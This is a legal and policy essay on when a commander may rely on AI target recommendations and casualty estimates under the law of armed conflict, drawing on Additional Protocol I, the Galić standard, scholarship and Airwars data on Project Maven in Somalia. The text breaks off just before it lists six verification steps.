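# When a Commander May Rely on AI Target Recommendations and Casualty Estimates

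## The legal test and where AI enters it

Armed forces now use software to help pick targets and forecast how many civilians a strike will kill. These decision support systems analyse data and offer information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Under the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, that person stays responsible for the attack, and anyone who judges it afterwards must ask what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available. Software now supplies much of that information, and lawyers and officers disagree about when a commander may rely on it.

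An imagined strike on a house illustrates the disagreement. A commander in an operations centre is watching drone video of a two-storey home at the edge of a town. One system has matched the phone of a man inside to a pattern of calls and movements typical of an enemy armed group, and it lists him as a fighter. Another system estimates that three civilians are in the house with him. Her analysts think he will leave soon and that they will then lose track of him, so she has about ten minutes to decide. Everything she knows about the man and the house comes from the screens.

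### The rules

The main rules for her decision are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) sets out the proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from it if it would fail this test. No number of deaths is excessive in itself. Three might be lawful if the man is about to fire rockets at a city, but unlawful if he is guarding a storeroom. Israeli military lawyers wrote in a 2006 manual that there is "no set formula" for the weighing and that it is "a question of degree" (quoted in Gisel, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016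 meeting of some twenty experts in Quebec).

Proportionality applies only when the attacker is aiming at a military objective. Nobody may attack a civilian on purpose, however large the gain. The commander therefore has to settle who the man is before she weighs civilian harm against military gain, and Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires her to "do everything feasible to verify" that her target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances. She can't do much in ten minutes, but she may still have time to ask an analyst who else uses that phone, or to move a second camera. Queguiner, writing on precautions in attack, says the wording is loose because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable in war, but insists that these rules are still clear standards of conduct. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also requires her to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian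 harm to a minimum, which might mean using a smaller bomb or waiting until he is alone on the road.

These duties continue after she gives the order. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm would be excessive. The experts in Quebec gave the example of a pilot who arrives to find more civilians than the planners expected and must reassess. They added that many pilots today never see what they hit, because the coordinates are programmed in advance. So in the imagined strike, much of this duty falls in practice on whoever is still watching the video.

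If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses. The commander therefore starts by presuming that the man is a civilian and the house is a home, and she needs evidence to conclude otherwise. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, a gap that is more awkward when a program attaches a probability to a name than it was when the evidence was an informant's word.

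### States outside the treaty

Israel never signed the Protocol, and the United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so none of the three is a party. The Protocol's articles bind these states only so far as the articles match customary international law, the rules that bind states generally because states follow them in practice and accept them as law.

The standard reference on this custom is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its chapter on proportionality, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, online edition), restates the treaty rule almost word for word. It finds the rule binding both in wars between states and in wars against or among armed groups, so a lawyer need not decide which kind of war is under way before applying it. The study also treats the precautions in Article 57 as custom. Diakonia's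 *IHL principle of precautions in attack* traces the general duty to the study's Rule 15, and the specific duties to verify, assess and cancel are in Rules 16, 18 and 19. US government lawyers objected to the study's method soon after it came out, but, as Gisel notes, nobody disputes that the proportionality rule exists.

Customary law is less settled on how to classify a person whose status is in doubt. Henckaerts, summarising the study in 2005, listed this among the issues that still needed clarifying. He also conceded that state practice gives no more help than the treaty on how to balance military advantage against civilian losses. All three states, then, must verify targets, weigh expected civilian losses against military advantage, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but it is harder to hold them to the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1).

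### The reasonable commander

The usual statement of the standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom a United Nations tribunal convicted in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a strike's lawfulness depends on the casualties a reasonable officer would have expected at the moment of decision, even if the strike kills many more people or, by luck, nobody. Ignorance is a poor defence, because the relevant information is whatever was reasonably available from all sources, and the duty to verify obliges the commander to look for it.

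How far this standard constrains a commander is open to argument. The Quebec experts split over whether it is objective or subjective, and Gisel records a mention of research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. The standard does have at least one firm consequence for software. As Trabucco and Larsen (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a commander with reasonable grounds to doubt a system's reliability must stop using it, even if her superiors have ordered its use. A separate, narrower test determines whether an honest mistake could also make her criminally liable.

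### Where the software sits

Few strikes begin with a commander at a screen. The United States and its allies organise the work as a joint targeting cycle, a sequence that runs from the aims of a campaign to the inspection of the rubble. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sets out its six phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, go through the uses of AI along a condensed version of the same cycle. Put together, their accounts look like this:

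| Phase | What the staff do | Where decision support enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and objectives | Set the goals of the campaign | Hardly at all so far, apart from wargames that may shape the goals indirectly |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Find, verify and rank targets | Target recommendations and rankings, often from data on people's habits and movements |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Compare weapons and their likely effects | Casualty estimates and suggestions of munitions |
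| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Weigh harm against advantage, approve or refuse, assign aircraft or guns | Everything from the earlier phases, sometimes with a recommended course of action |
| 5. Mission execution | Track the target and strike | Location tracking and alerts |
| 6. Assessment | Measure the damage and draw lessons | Automated damage assessment, which feeds later strikes |

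The phases overlap and loop back in practice. The legal weighing happens in phase 4, but most of what goes into it comes from phases 2 and 3. By the time the file reaches the commander, several people may have handled the man's name, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI outputs early can make it harder to reconstruct later how the decision was made. Dorsey has a related concern about the casualty estimate. A commander who sees the figure three before she has thought about the house for herself may keep her own judgment close to that number, even when newer information suggests a different one.

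The imagined strike would be dynamic targeting, in which a target turns up too late for the planned process. Deliberate targeting, by contrast, is used against targets that the staff have studied and approved in advance. Trabucco and Larsen stress that both follow the same procedural steps and legal rules, and that the large difference is time. The Quebec experts agreed that an attacker must assess military advantage and estimate civilian harm even for a target of opportunity, using whatever information is at hand. One of them said that in his experience forces had called off more attacks on such targets than they had carried out. This is only one man's recollection, but it illustrates that a short deadline is also a reason to let a target go.

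None of these systems fires a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a false identification can kill directly. Blanchard and Bruun write that a false output from a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The difference between the two kinds of system can be small. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which it selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it engages by itself. If the operator approves every recommendation without looking, the manual mode works much like the automatic one.

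### Three kinds of output

The commander in the example has two AI outputs, a target recommendation and a casualty estimate. Some systems could also recommend whether to strike. People arguing about AI in targeting often conflate these outputs, although relying on each is a different act.

A target recommendation names a person, building or object as a possible target. It is mostly a factual claim that evidence can disprove, but it can also apply a legal category, as when a system lists a man as a fighter. Henckaerts pointed out that in wars against armed groups, state practice is ambiguous on whether members of these groups may be attacked because they are members, or are civilians who lose their protection only when they take a direct part in the fighting. Someone had to choose a working definition before the system could produce a list, and Blanchard and Bruun observe that such decisions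 can be made as early as design and development. If the developers counted a group's drivers and paymasters as fighters, a commander who acts on that label has adopted their reading of the law, perhaps without knowing it.

A casualty estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of how many civilians it will kill or injure. Analysts and models derive it from factors such as the weapon's effects and the likely number of people in the building, and investigators can later compare it with the actual toll. The estimate does not establish whether that toll is acceptable, but it often determines who decides. Several armed forces require a higher authority to approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds a set cutoff, which the US calls the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the cutoff is three, the commander may approve the strike on the house herself when three deaths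 are expected, but must refer it upwards when four are expected. Staying under the cutoff does not make an attack proportionate, though Dorsey fears that commanders will come to treat it that way.

A recommendation on whether to strike goes further than either, because it includes an answer to the proportionality question that the commander must decide. Trabucco and Larsen describe a similar product, AIP for Defense, launched by the US software company Palantir in 2023. It can generate several courses of action, send them to a commander for approval, and propose targeting options. Trabucco and Larsen found no public information on the legal framework behind those options. Any program that ranks a strike on the house above waiting, or the reverse, has to trade civilian lives against military advantage at some rate, even if its designers never wrote that rate down. An investigator could check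 an estimate of three deaths against the actual count, but would have no similar way to check whether three deaths were too many.

### What a wrong name does to the weighing

Some errors in these outputs do more damage than others. If the casualty estimate is three civilians but five are in the house, the commander underestimates the harm but is right about the military advantage. Suppose instead that the estimate is accurate but the identification is wrong, and the man is a schoolteacher who bought a second-hand phone. The commander believes she is weighing three civilian lives against the removal of a fighter, but the strike will kill four civilians, including the teacher, and bring no military advantage. This single error makes her wrong about both the harm and the advantage, and an accurate casualty estimate does not reveal it.

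A little arithmetic shows how quickly this happens short of certainty. Let *p* be the probability that the man really is a fighter, and let *A* be the military advantage of killing him if he is. The expected advantage is then *pA*, and the expected number of civilian deaths is 3 + (1 − *p*), since he counts as a fourth civilian if the system is wrong. Dividing the deaths by the advantage gives

(4 − *p*) / (*pA*).

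If the identification is certain, the strike is expected to cause 3 deaths per unit of *A*. At *p* = 0.9 the figure is about 3.4, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 7. Most of the rise comes from the fall in expected advantage, which halves at *p* = 0.5, while expected deaths rise only from 3 to 3.5. A screen that shows "fighter" without a probability leaves the commander to weigh the strike as if *p* were 1.

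The law contains no such formula. A lawyer might object that the risk of mistaken identity belongs under the duty to verify and the rules on doubt, and that at *p* = 0.5 the commander should never reach the stage of weighing harm against advantage. Gisel does, however, report a similar suggestion, that a commander must balance the advantage and the harm together with the certainty of each. The same mistake can also make the casualty cutoff fail. With a cutoff of three, the decision stays with her because of the estimate, although the strike would really cause four deaths and the decision should have gone to her superiors.

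If the man was a schoolteacher, there was no military objective in the house and, strictly, the proportionality rule did not apply. The commander's defence would be that she reasonably believed otherwise. If that belief came from a program, the defence depends on her reasons for trusting it.

The question is therefore when a commander acts reasonably in relying on a target recommendation or a casualty estimate to decide on an attack. There are four main views. The first is that AI output is intelligence like any other, and a commander may use it as she would use an analyst's report. The second is that every target recommendation needs independent verification, meaning a check against evidence other than the system's own output. The third is that software may supply casualty estimates, but nobody may delegate the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. The fourth is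 that the main duty falls on the armed force that tests and fields the system, with a lesser duty on the commander, who may have only ten minutes to use it.

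## The view that AI output is intelligence like any other

Commanders have long acted on reports they could not fully check. An informant may lie to settle a grudge or an analyst may misread a photograph, and the officer who acts on their work has often met neither of them. The law allows for this, because the Galić test requires reasonable use of the available information, not certainty. People who take the first view therefore treat the program that matched the man's phone as one more source. They think the commander watching the house may rely on it as far as its record and her other information justify, just as she would rely on a person.

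### Uncertainty before AI

Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, supports this view with the history of bombing. In the Second World War, half the bombs from a typical American raid landed more than about 1,200 feet from the aiming point. When 47 B-29 bombers attacked the Yawata steel works in the summer of 1944, one bomb out of 376 hit the target area. By the war in Vietnam, laser guidance had reduced the typical miss to 25 feet. Chapa argues that commanders had a duty to weigh expected harm against expected gain throughout this period, however uncertain the outcome, and that the same duty can govern the use of AI. This argument does not depend on whether the raids of 1944 showed restraint.

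Intelligence about targets was no more certain. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, President Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on a supposed meeting of its leaders at Khost in Afghanistan and on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant suspected of making nerve gas. The missiles hit their targets, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar, and people still dispute whether the plant had anything to do with chemical weapons. Chapa uses the case to explain the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between what is right given the evidence and what is right given the facts. The legal test is based on the evidence, so a commander who made reasonable use of good evidence acted lawfully even if it came from a program and turned out to be wrong.

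### Good faith in counterfire

Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, takes this position in *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point. The article concerns counterfire, which means shooting at enemy artillery before it can move, and examines three US systems that process large amounts of data and recommend attacks. One is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors.

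Ezekannagha starts from the rule in the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual that commanders must assess the available information in good faith. AI systems change what counts as available because they sort more data than a staff could read in time. Good faith therefore depends less on how much the commander knew and more on how she processed the information she had. Ezekannagha concludes that, to comply with the rule, commanders must become familiar with how the systems work and build them into their planning. They need not accept every recommendation, and the greatest legal risk comes when a commander accepts one in which the proportionality assessment already looks settled.

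The article recommends five procedures:

- Units check on a schedule that target databases, environmental assumptions and the commander's guidance are current.
- A named person at each level of command manages the system and monitors its updates.
- Users train to recognise flawed or incomplete inputs, as well as to operate the software.
- Changes to no-strike lists or to the settings for estimating civilian harm need approval at a defined level.
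- Targeting teams repeat their training and certification at regular intervals.

Ezekannagha adds that operators must be able to edit the fire commands a system generates. If they cannot, the system is in effect making the legal determination, even though a human formally authorises the shot. The law also requires more care when there is more time. A unit returning fire may act on incomplete information, while one planning an attack must use the extra time to validate its targets.

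This is ordinary reliance, but it requires a good deal of preparation. It also concerns an unusually easy kind of target, because an enemy gun is a military objective by its nature. The remaining doubts are mainly whether it has moved and who is nearby. In the imagined strike, the main doubt is whether the man is a fighter. Ezekannagha's duty to know the system still applies there, but without the same confidence about what the target is.

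Tal Mimran, an Israeli law professor who has served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser to the Israeli military, takes a related position in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*. He writes that a commander evaluating a possible target should start with the underlying sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, then apply professional discretion, including knowledge of who nearby is especially vulnerable. Mimran presents this as the Israeli military's own practice. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) disputes that account.

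This standard is stricter than the comparison with an analyst's report might suggest, because officers often act on a report's conclusion without opening the material behind it. Under Mimran's procedure, the commander watching the house would look at the call records herself and check how old the pictures are, which would take a fair part of her ten minutes. Mimran acknowledges that a rapid flow of suggested targets may leave too little time for such judgment.

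### From permission to duty

Some writers go further and argue that a commander who has a good system is wrong to ignore it. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, point to the weaknesses of human staffs. Planners stay too close to the first list of options they see, and groups of analysts talk one another into agreement. Large volumes of data and a shortage of time make both errors more likely. Software can process more of the data and compare competing explanations of it. The paper concludes that ignoring this help, and so potentially increasing the risk to soldiers and civilians, "would be irresponsible and unethical". *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report by Lewis and Ilachinski for the US research organisation CNA, also discusses how AI could reduce harm to civilians. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*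 (2026) argues more harshly that leaders who abstain from using AI are still to blame, because they accept harm that they could have foreseen and avoided.

These are ethical arguments, but a lawyer could build a legal one from the duty to verify in Article 57. Suppose a system already in the commander's operations centre can check within two minutes whether the phone has changed hands. Running that check is practicable. If it is also reliable, a commander who skips it has failed to do something feasible and has breached the duty to verify, even if the man turns out to be a fighter. Ezekannagha comes close to this conclusion, stating that using AI can itself be a feasible precaution and asking whether a decision-maker who fails to understand or use a fielded system also fails the good-faith requirement. Ezekannagha leaves the question open and notes that the law does not oblige anyone to adopt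 a particular technology.

The argument depends on the system being reliable, which Meerveld and colleagues do not measure. Their examples range from terrain analysis to sensors that detect when an officer's mind is wandering, but they do not compare civilian harm with and without AI. They also accept that machine learning has biases of its own, partly because it learns from records of past human decisions. *Context is Everything*, a later paper by two of them (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), proposes a framework that ties responsibility for military AI to the context in which it is used, which sounds less like a general duty to use AI.

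A further limit depends on the system's purpose. A program that warns of children entering the courtyard can only stop or delay a strike, whereas one that proposes new names leads to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. The duty to take precautions exists to reduce the harm from attacks. It may well oblige a commander to consult the warning program, but it gives her no reason to run a program that looks for more people to attack.

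### Putting a number on doubt

If commanders come to use such systems routinely, the standard for judging commanders may also change. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI will make the law of targeting more objective, because a program cannot apply a word like "doubt" until somebody turns it into a parameter. Article 50(1) sets no figure for the presumption of civilian status, so an armed force that wants software to apply the presumption has to choose one. Vestner offers 80 per cent certainty as an example. The figure could vary with the situation, but Vestner thinks it could never fall below 50 per cent, since the attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

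Vestner expects the same to happen to other vague terms. A force might decide that a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of sparing civilians is not feasible when the military disadvantage is high. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on their intent. Sensors cannot observe intent, so Vestner predicts that programs will infer it from behaviour or leave it out. Over time, preset levels of statistical certainty would replace the standard of the reasonable commander acting in good faith. Vestner thinks these levels would spread to decisions made without AI, because one set of definitions is simpler for a large organisation.

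A commander would then find some decisions harder to defend. If her force has set the threshold at 80 per cent and the screen shows 72, she cannot easily argue that reasonable officers differ. Ezekannagha reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that better information raises the level of precaution the law expects. But a threshold can also make her less careful if she stops inquiring once it is reached.

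Eighty per cent is not especially strict either. In the imagined strike, *p* = 0.8 gives 4 expected civilian deaths per unit of military advantage, compared with 3 when the identification is certain. If a force killed 1,000 people with accurate scores of exactly 80 per cent, 200 of them would be civilians whom the system had listed as fighters. Vestner's figures are illustrations, and no treaty sets such a number. Vestner concedes that states may prefer to leave it unset, because vague rules give them more freedom.

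### How far the comparison with an analyst holds

The commander can ask a human analyst why he thinks the man is a fighter. He might answer that the phone called the same three numbers before each of the last four rocket attacks, and she can then ask who else had the phone on those days. A deep-learning system gives her much less reasoning to examine. It learns statistical patterns from training data and may rely on ones that no person would have chosen. Chapa points out that neither its users nor its developers can predict exactly what it will produce.

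For this reason Chapa, who otherwise stresses continuity with older weapons, does not treat the new systems as ordinary tools. A commander can use laser-guided missiles without understanding optics, but to recognise when a neural network is likely to fail, she needs some knowledge of how it works, which she will not get from practice in operating it. Mimran's procedure avoids part of this problem because the commander can question the underlying evidence even when she cannot question the program, but it works only if the system lets her see that evidence.

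Analysts' and programs' expressions of doubt are harder to compare. A good analyst says "probably" when he means it, and an experienced commander learns which of her analysts are overconfident. Analysts also hide doubts, though, especially from a superior who plainly wants to strike. A program has no career reason to hide doubt, and a score of 72 per cent is more exact than "probably". But the score is useful only if it matches how often the program is right, and a program can give a high score to a kind of case that its training data never included.

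The largest difference between AI recommendations and human ones appears across many strikes. Suppose a force acts on 100 recommendations, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are when many people work separately, about 10 will be wrong and almost never more than 20. Now suppose that all 100 come from a single rule, which has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that makes every recommendation wrong. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100.

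Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. A program that misreads second-hand phones will do so in every town where it runs, while an analyst with the same blind spot affects only the files he handles. Engineers can correct the program's fault everywhere at once, but they have to notice it first, and a commander who sees only her own strike will take it for an isolated mistake.

Software could have a better-documented track record than human sources, because testers can run a program on thousands of cases with known answers, which nobody can do with an informant. The results apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a force at war would have to keep checking them against what its strikes hit. If it did and shared the results with its commanders, they would know more about the program than about most human sources. Armed forces rarely publish such records, so outsiders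 have to reconstruct them from reports of the strikes.

### Project Maven in Somalia

One attempt at this is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 for the civilian harm monitor Airwars. *Maven's dawn* examines Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that trained software to detect people and vehicles in drone video, and draws on a book about the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Manson, the software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, when the US was already fighting the armed group al-Shabaab in the country.

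Shabibi opens with a strike in Syria that shows what this sort of detection can establish. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was believing that the people inside were hostile. A human lookout who reported the same vehicle could have led the commander to the same mistake.

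For Somalia, the study compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Airwars compiles its records largely from local reports and grades their credibility. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

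| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

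The US also changed its rules during the period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, even if the person did not pose a threat to the US, as the old rules had required, and that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. The study mentions that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules were also in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones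 either.

A bigger obstacle is that the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi can compare the years before and after its arrival but not strikes with and without it. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while the looser rules made them more dangerous. They also do not show that Maven caused any deaths.

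The study is still a problem for anyone who argues for a duty to use AI, because that argument needs evidence of a benefit. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians", but the Somali figures don't support this claim. They also illustrate how a system could make each strike safer and still lead to more civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes. Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. With 153 strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall by more than half, from 0.39 to 0.16, to keep total deaths at 25.

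All of this concerns the first generation of the software. Manson reports that its detection accuracy fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, but that figure is not specific to Somalia, where the drone footage first used to train it was recorded. Current systems are far more capable. A similar study of recent strikes would be more useful to a commander today, but it would be difficult to carry out. US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. Even its earlier estimates differed widely from those of Airwars. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the campaign since 2007, puts civilian deaths at between 91 and 167, while US forces had confirmed five.

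## The view that every recommendation needs independent verification

A commander seldom has a reliable record of how often a system has been right, so many lawyers want more than trust in its general performance. They hold that she may act on a target recommendation only if a person has checked it against evidence from outside the system and she understands the system well enough to recognise when it is likely to fail.

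The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2025, says most directly that users should cross-check a system's output against all other reasonably available intelligence. They should never treat the output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, because other sources may show that it is wrong or omits context. The ICRC calls its own recommendations preliminary. It does not oppose the software, which it thinks could help armed forces avoid harming civilians, but it objects to an officer who attacks on the output alone and so becomes a "human rubber stamp".

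Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, goes further and calls on states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted rules and safeguards. Its main legal argument is that a system's inference may be unreliable in ways the screen does not show, and that the commander then applies the law to a picture of the situation she cannot test.

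In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023 in light of the duty to take precautions. They argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. In a submission to the United Nations, posted by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Dorsey, Bo and two colleagues add that people tend to regard a system's errors as non-critical because they assume human review will catch them. The four academics think this review is frequently superficial. If they are right, armed forces are tolerating errors because they rely on a safeguard that often doesn't work. The submission gives no figures for how often this happens.

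### From the duty to verify to a second source

The legal argument begins with the duty to verify in Article 57. An AI recommendation is only a claim about the target's status, and a commander can't verify it by rereading it, any more than she could verify an informant's letter that way. If other evidence exists and she has time to get it, the duty requires her to check it.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Israel Law Review, 2025), Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake. These stages are deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing the method and features for sorting people into those groups, having the system and its operator sort them, and finding the right person. Care at one stage does not make up for carelessness at another. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy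 in Belgrade in 1999 because its planners had mistaken it for a different building, and a more careful legal review of the intended target would not have prevented the strike.

Software also adds to the work of verification. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform doesn't need to know his name, and a team hunting a particular general already knows which side he is on. When a program picks a man out of a database, somebody has to establish both that the person in the data is a fighter and that the person in the house is the same man. In the imagined strike, the phone is the only evidence for both, so if it has changed hands, both conclusions are wrong.

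A phone pattern is also only indirect evidence. Changing phones every few months does not make a person a lawful target, as carrying ammunition for an armed group may, even if fighters change phones more often than other people. Wolf calls such signs proxy features and explains that a program can combine many weak ones into a strong indication. In one invented example, a person who shows nine such features has a 90 per cent probability of being a target, but one contrary fact, such as being a woman, reduces it to 0.1 per cent. The commander cannot tell in advance whether the system's data omits such a fact, and so has a strong reason to look for one.

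Wolf does not conclude that every recommendation needs every check. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", an armed force may weigh the time and staff a precaution takes, and the targets lost because of it, against the civilian lives it would save. A check that halves the errors saves far more people when 20 in every 100 recommendations are wrong than when only one is. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason for AI to mistakenly flag more civilians than human analysts do. The ICRC's rule is also limited to intelligence that is reasonably available.

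But a commander who is excused from a check because it is not feasible still lacks the evidence it would have produced. If she cannot find out who now carries the phone, she still has to decide whether she knows enough to treat the man as a fighter. Where the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) does not clearly bind a state, the state's rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force) may set a similar standard. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, describes that standard as positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate.

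### Why a second look at the same screen is not enough

An operator who doubts a recommendation can look at some of the data behind it and ask whether it seems right. Wolf calls this a human plausibility test and counts it as a possible precaution. It can catch a corrupted record or an impossibly fast car journey. It is much less useful for catching the mistake that threatens the schoolteacher. His phone made the suspicious calls when it belonged to someone else, so an analyst who rereads the call log will also find it suspicious. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the program's whole classification under normal time limits, and compares the plausibility test to a gut feeling.

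The alternative is to check the target for a feature that the system has not used. That feature must also distinguish fighters from civilians. Wolf's example comes from Gaza, where users of one Israeli system reportedly checked only that the target was male. This check would remove a woman listed by mistake, but any civilian man would pass it.

A hypothetical example shows what a good check adds. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 80 are fighters. If an analyst rereads the same data and approves them all, 20 civilians stay on the list. If the analyst instead consults a separate source that confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the civilians, the list shrinks to 72 fighters and 4 civilians. Its precision, the share of people on it who are fighters, rises from 80 to about 95 per cent, but the check also removes eight fighters from the list.

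This improvement depends on the second source making mistakes about different people than the system does. If both misidentify the same 20 civilians, the second source confirms all of them as fighters. The list then contains 72 fighters and 20 civilians. Its precision falls slightly, to 78 per cent, but the commander would feel more confident about it.

### When two systems share their data

Systems that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tracking program also places the man in the house, and a third program, which maps social contacts, links him to a known enemy leader. The commander now has three results that agree, but if all three programs take the man's name from one outdated phone register, she has only one piece of evidence. The same problem arises when two informants have heard the same rumour. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one planning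 process, an error in one can spread through the whole process.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, explain how old intelligence spreads. An outdated entry may sit harmlessly in a database for years. Once AI systems draw on that database, they can quickly turn the entry into a recommendation that looks ready for action, and a display that merges several systems makes it hard to see where the information came from. Woodcock and Dorsey were writing about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, but old intelligence could spread this way wherever forces share a database.

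Their article also discusses the use of large language models in targeting software. These models can write false statements as fluently as true ones. Even when a model summarises the target file correctly, the summary adds no new evidence, so it cannot corroborate anything.

Using different sensors does not guarantee independence either. A program that analyses video and one that analyses phone records may have learned the same bias if engineers trained both on the same list of known fighters. Wolf describes training data in which most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. If an armed force uses a program trained on such data in a town where the civilians belong to the same ethnic group as those targets, the program may flag the civilians because of their dress or appearance. Two programs with this fault would confirm each other's errors there.

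### Knowing when the system is likely to fail

To choose a useful check, the commander needs some idea of what the system gets wrong. Human Rights Watch lists several obstacles to this:

- The software may give no readable reasons for its output.
- Its users may not know what data went into it.
- Sensors, classifiers and displays may affect one another in ways that are hard to trace.
- The manufacturer may keep the design secret, or the armed force may classify it.
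- Users may lack documentation, training or time.

Some of these obstacles matter more than others. A commander who sees the man loading rockets into a van does not need to know why the system drew her attention to him. Not knowing what data the system used is more serious, because she then cannot tell whether a second source is independent. An informant, for example, cannot confirm the system's output if the informant's report was among its inputs.

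She should also know where the system has worked before. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another, with nothing to alert its users. That is too sweeping, since some systems adapt to new places better than others. The ICRC says training data can lose their value soon after fighting begins, because each side changes its habits to surprise the other. Once fighters learn that frequently changing phones attracts attention, they may stop, and the people who still do it will mostly be civilians.

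The ICRC proposes that displays let users challenge an output and see how current the data are and how much weight each dataset carries. It also proposes that developers record the limits of their tests, including whether they tested the system only in simulation, and make that record available to users. Armed forces, it says, should train users to recognise the system's weaknesses and their own tendency to defer to it. A commander could learn all of this without understanding the mathematics.

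### Six steps at the house

No treaty sets out a procedure for checking an AI recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support systems. But the duties in Article 57, combined with the proposals of the ICRC and Wolf, suggest six steps. The commander watching the house could work through them in her ten minutes as follows.

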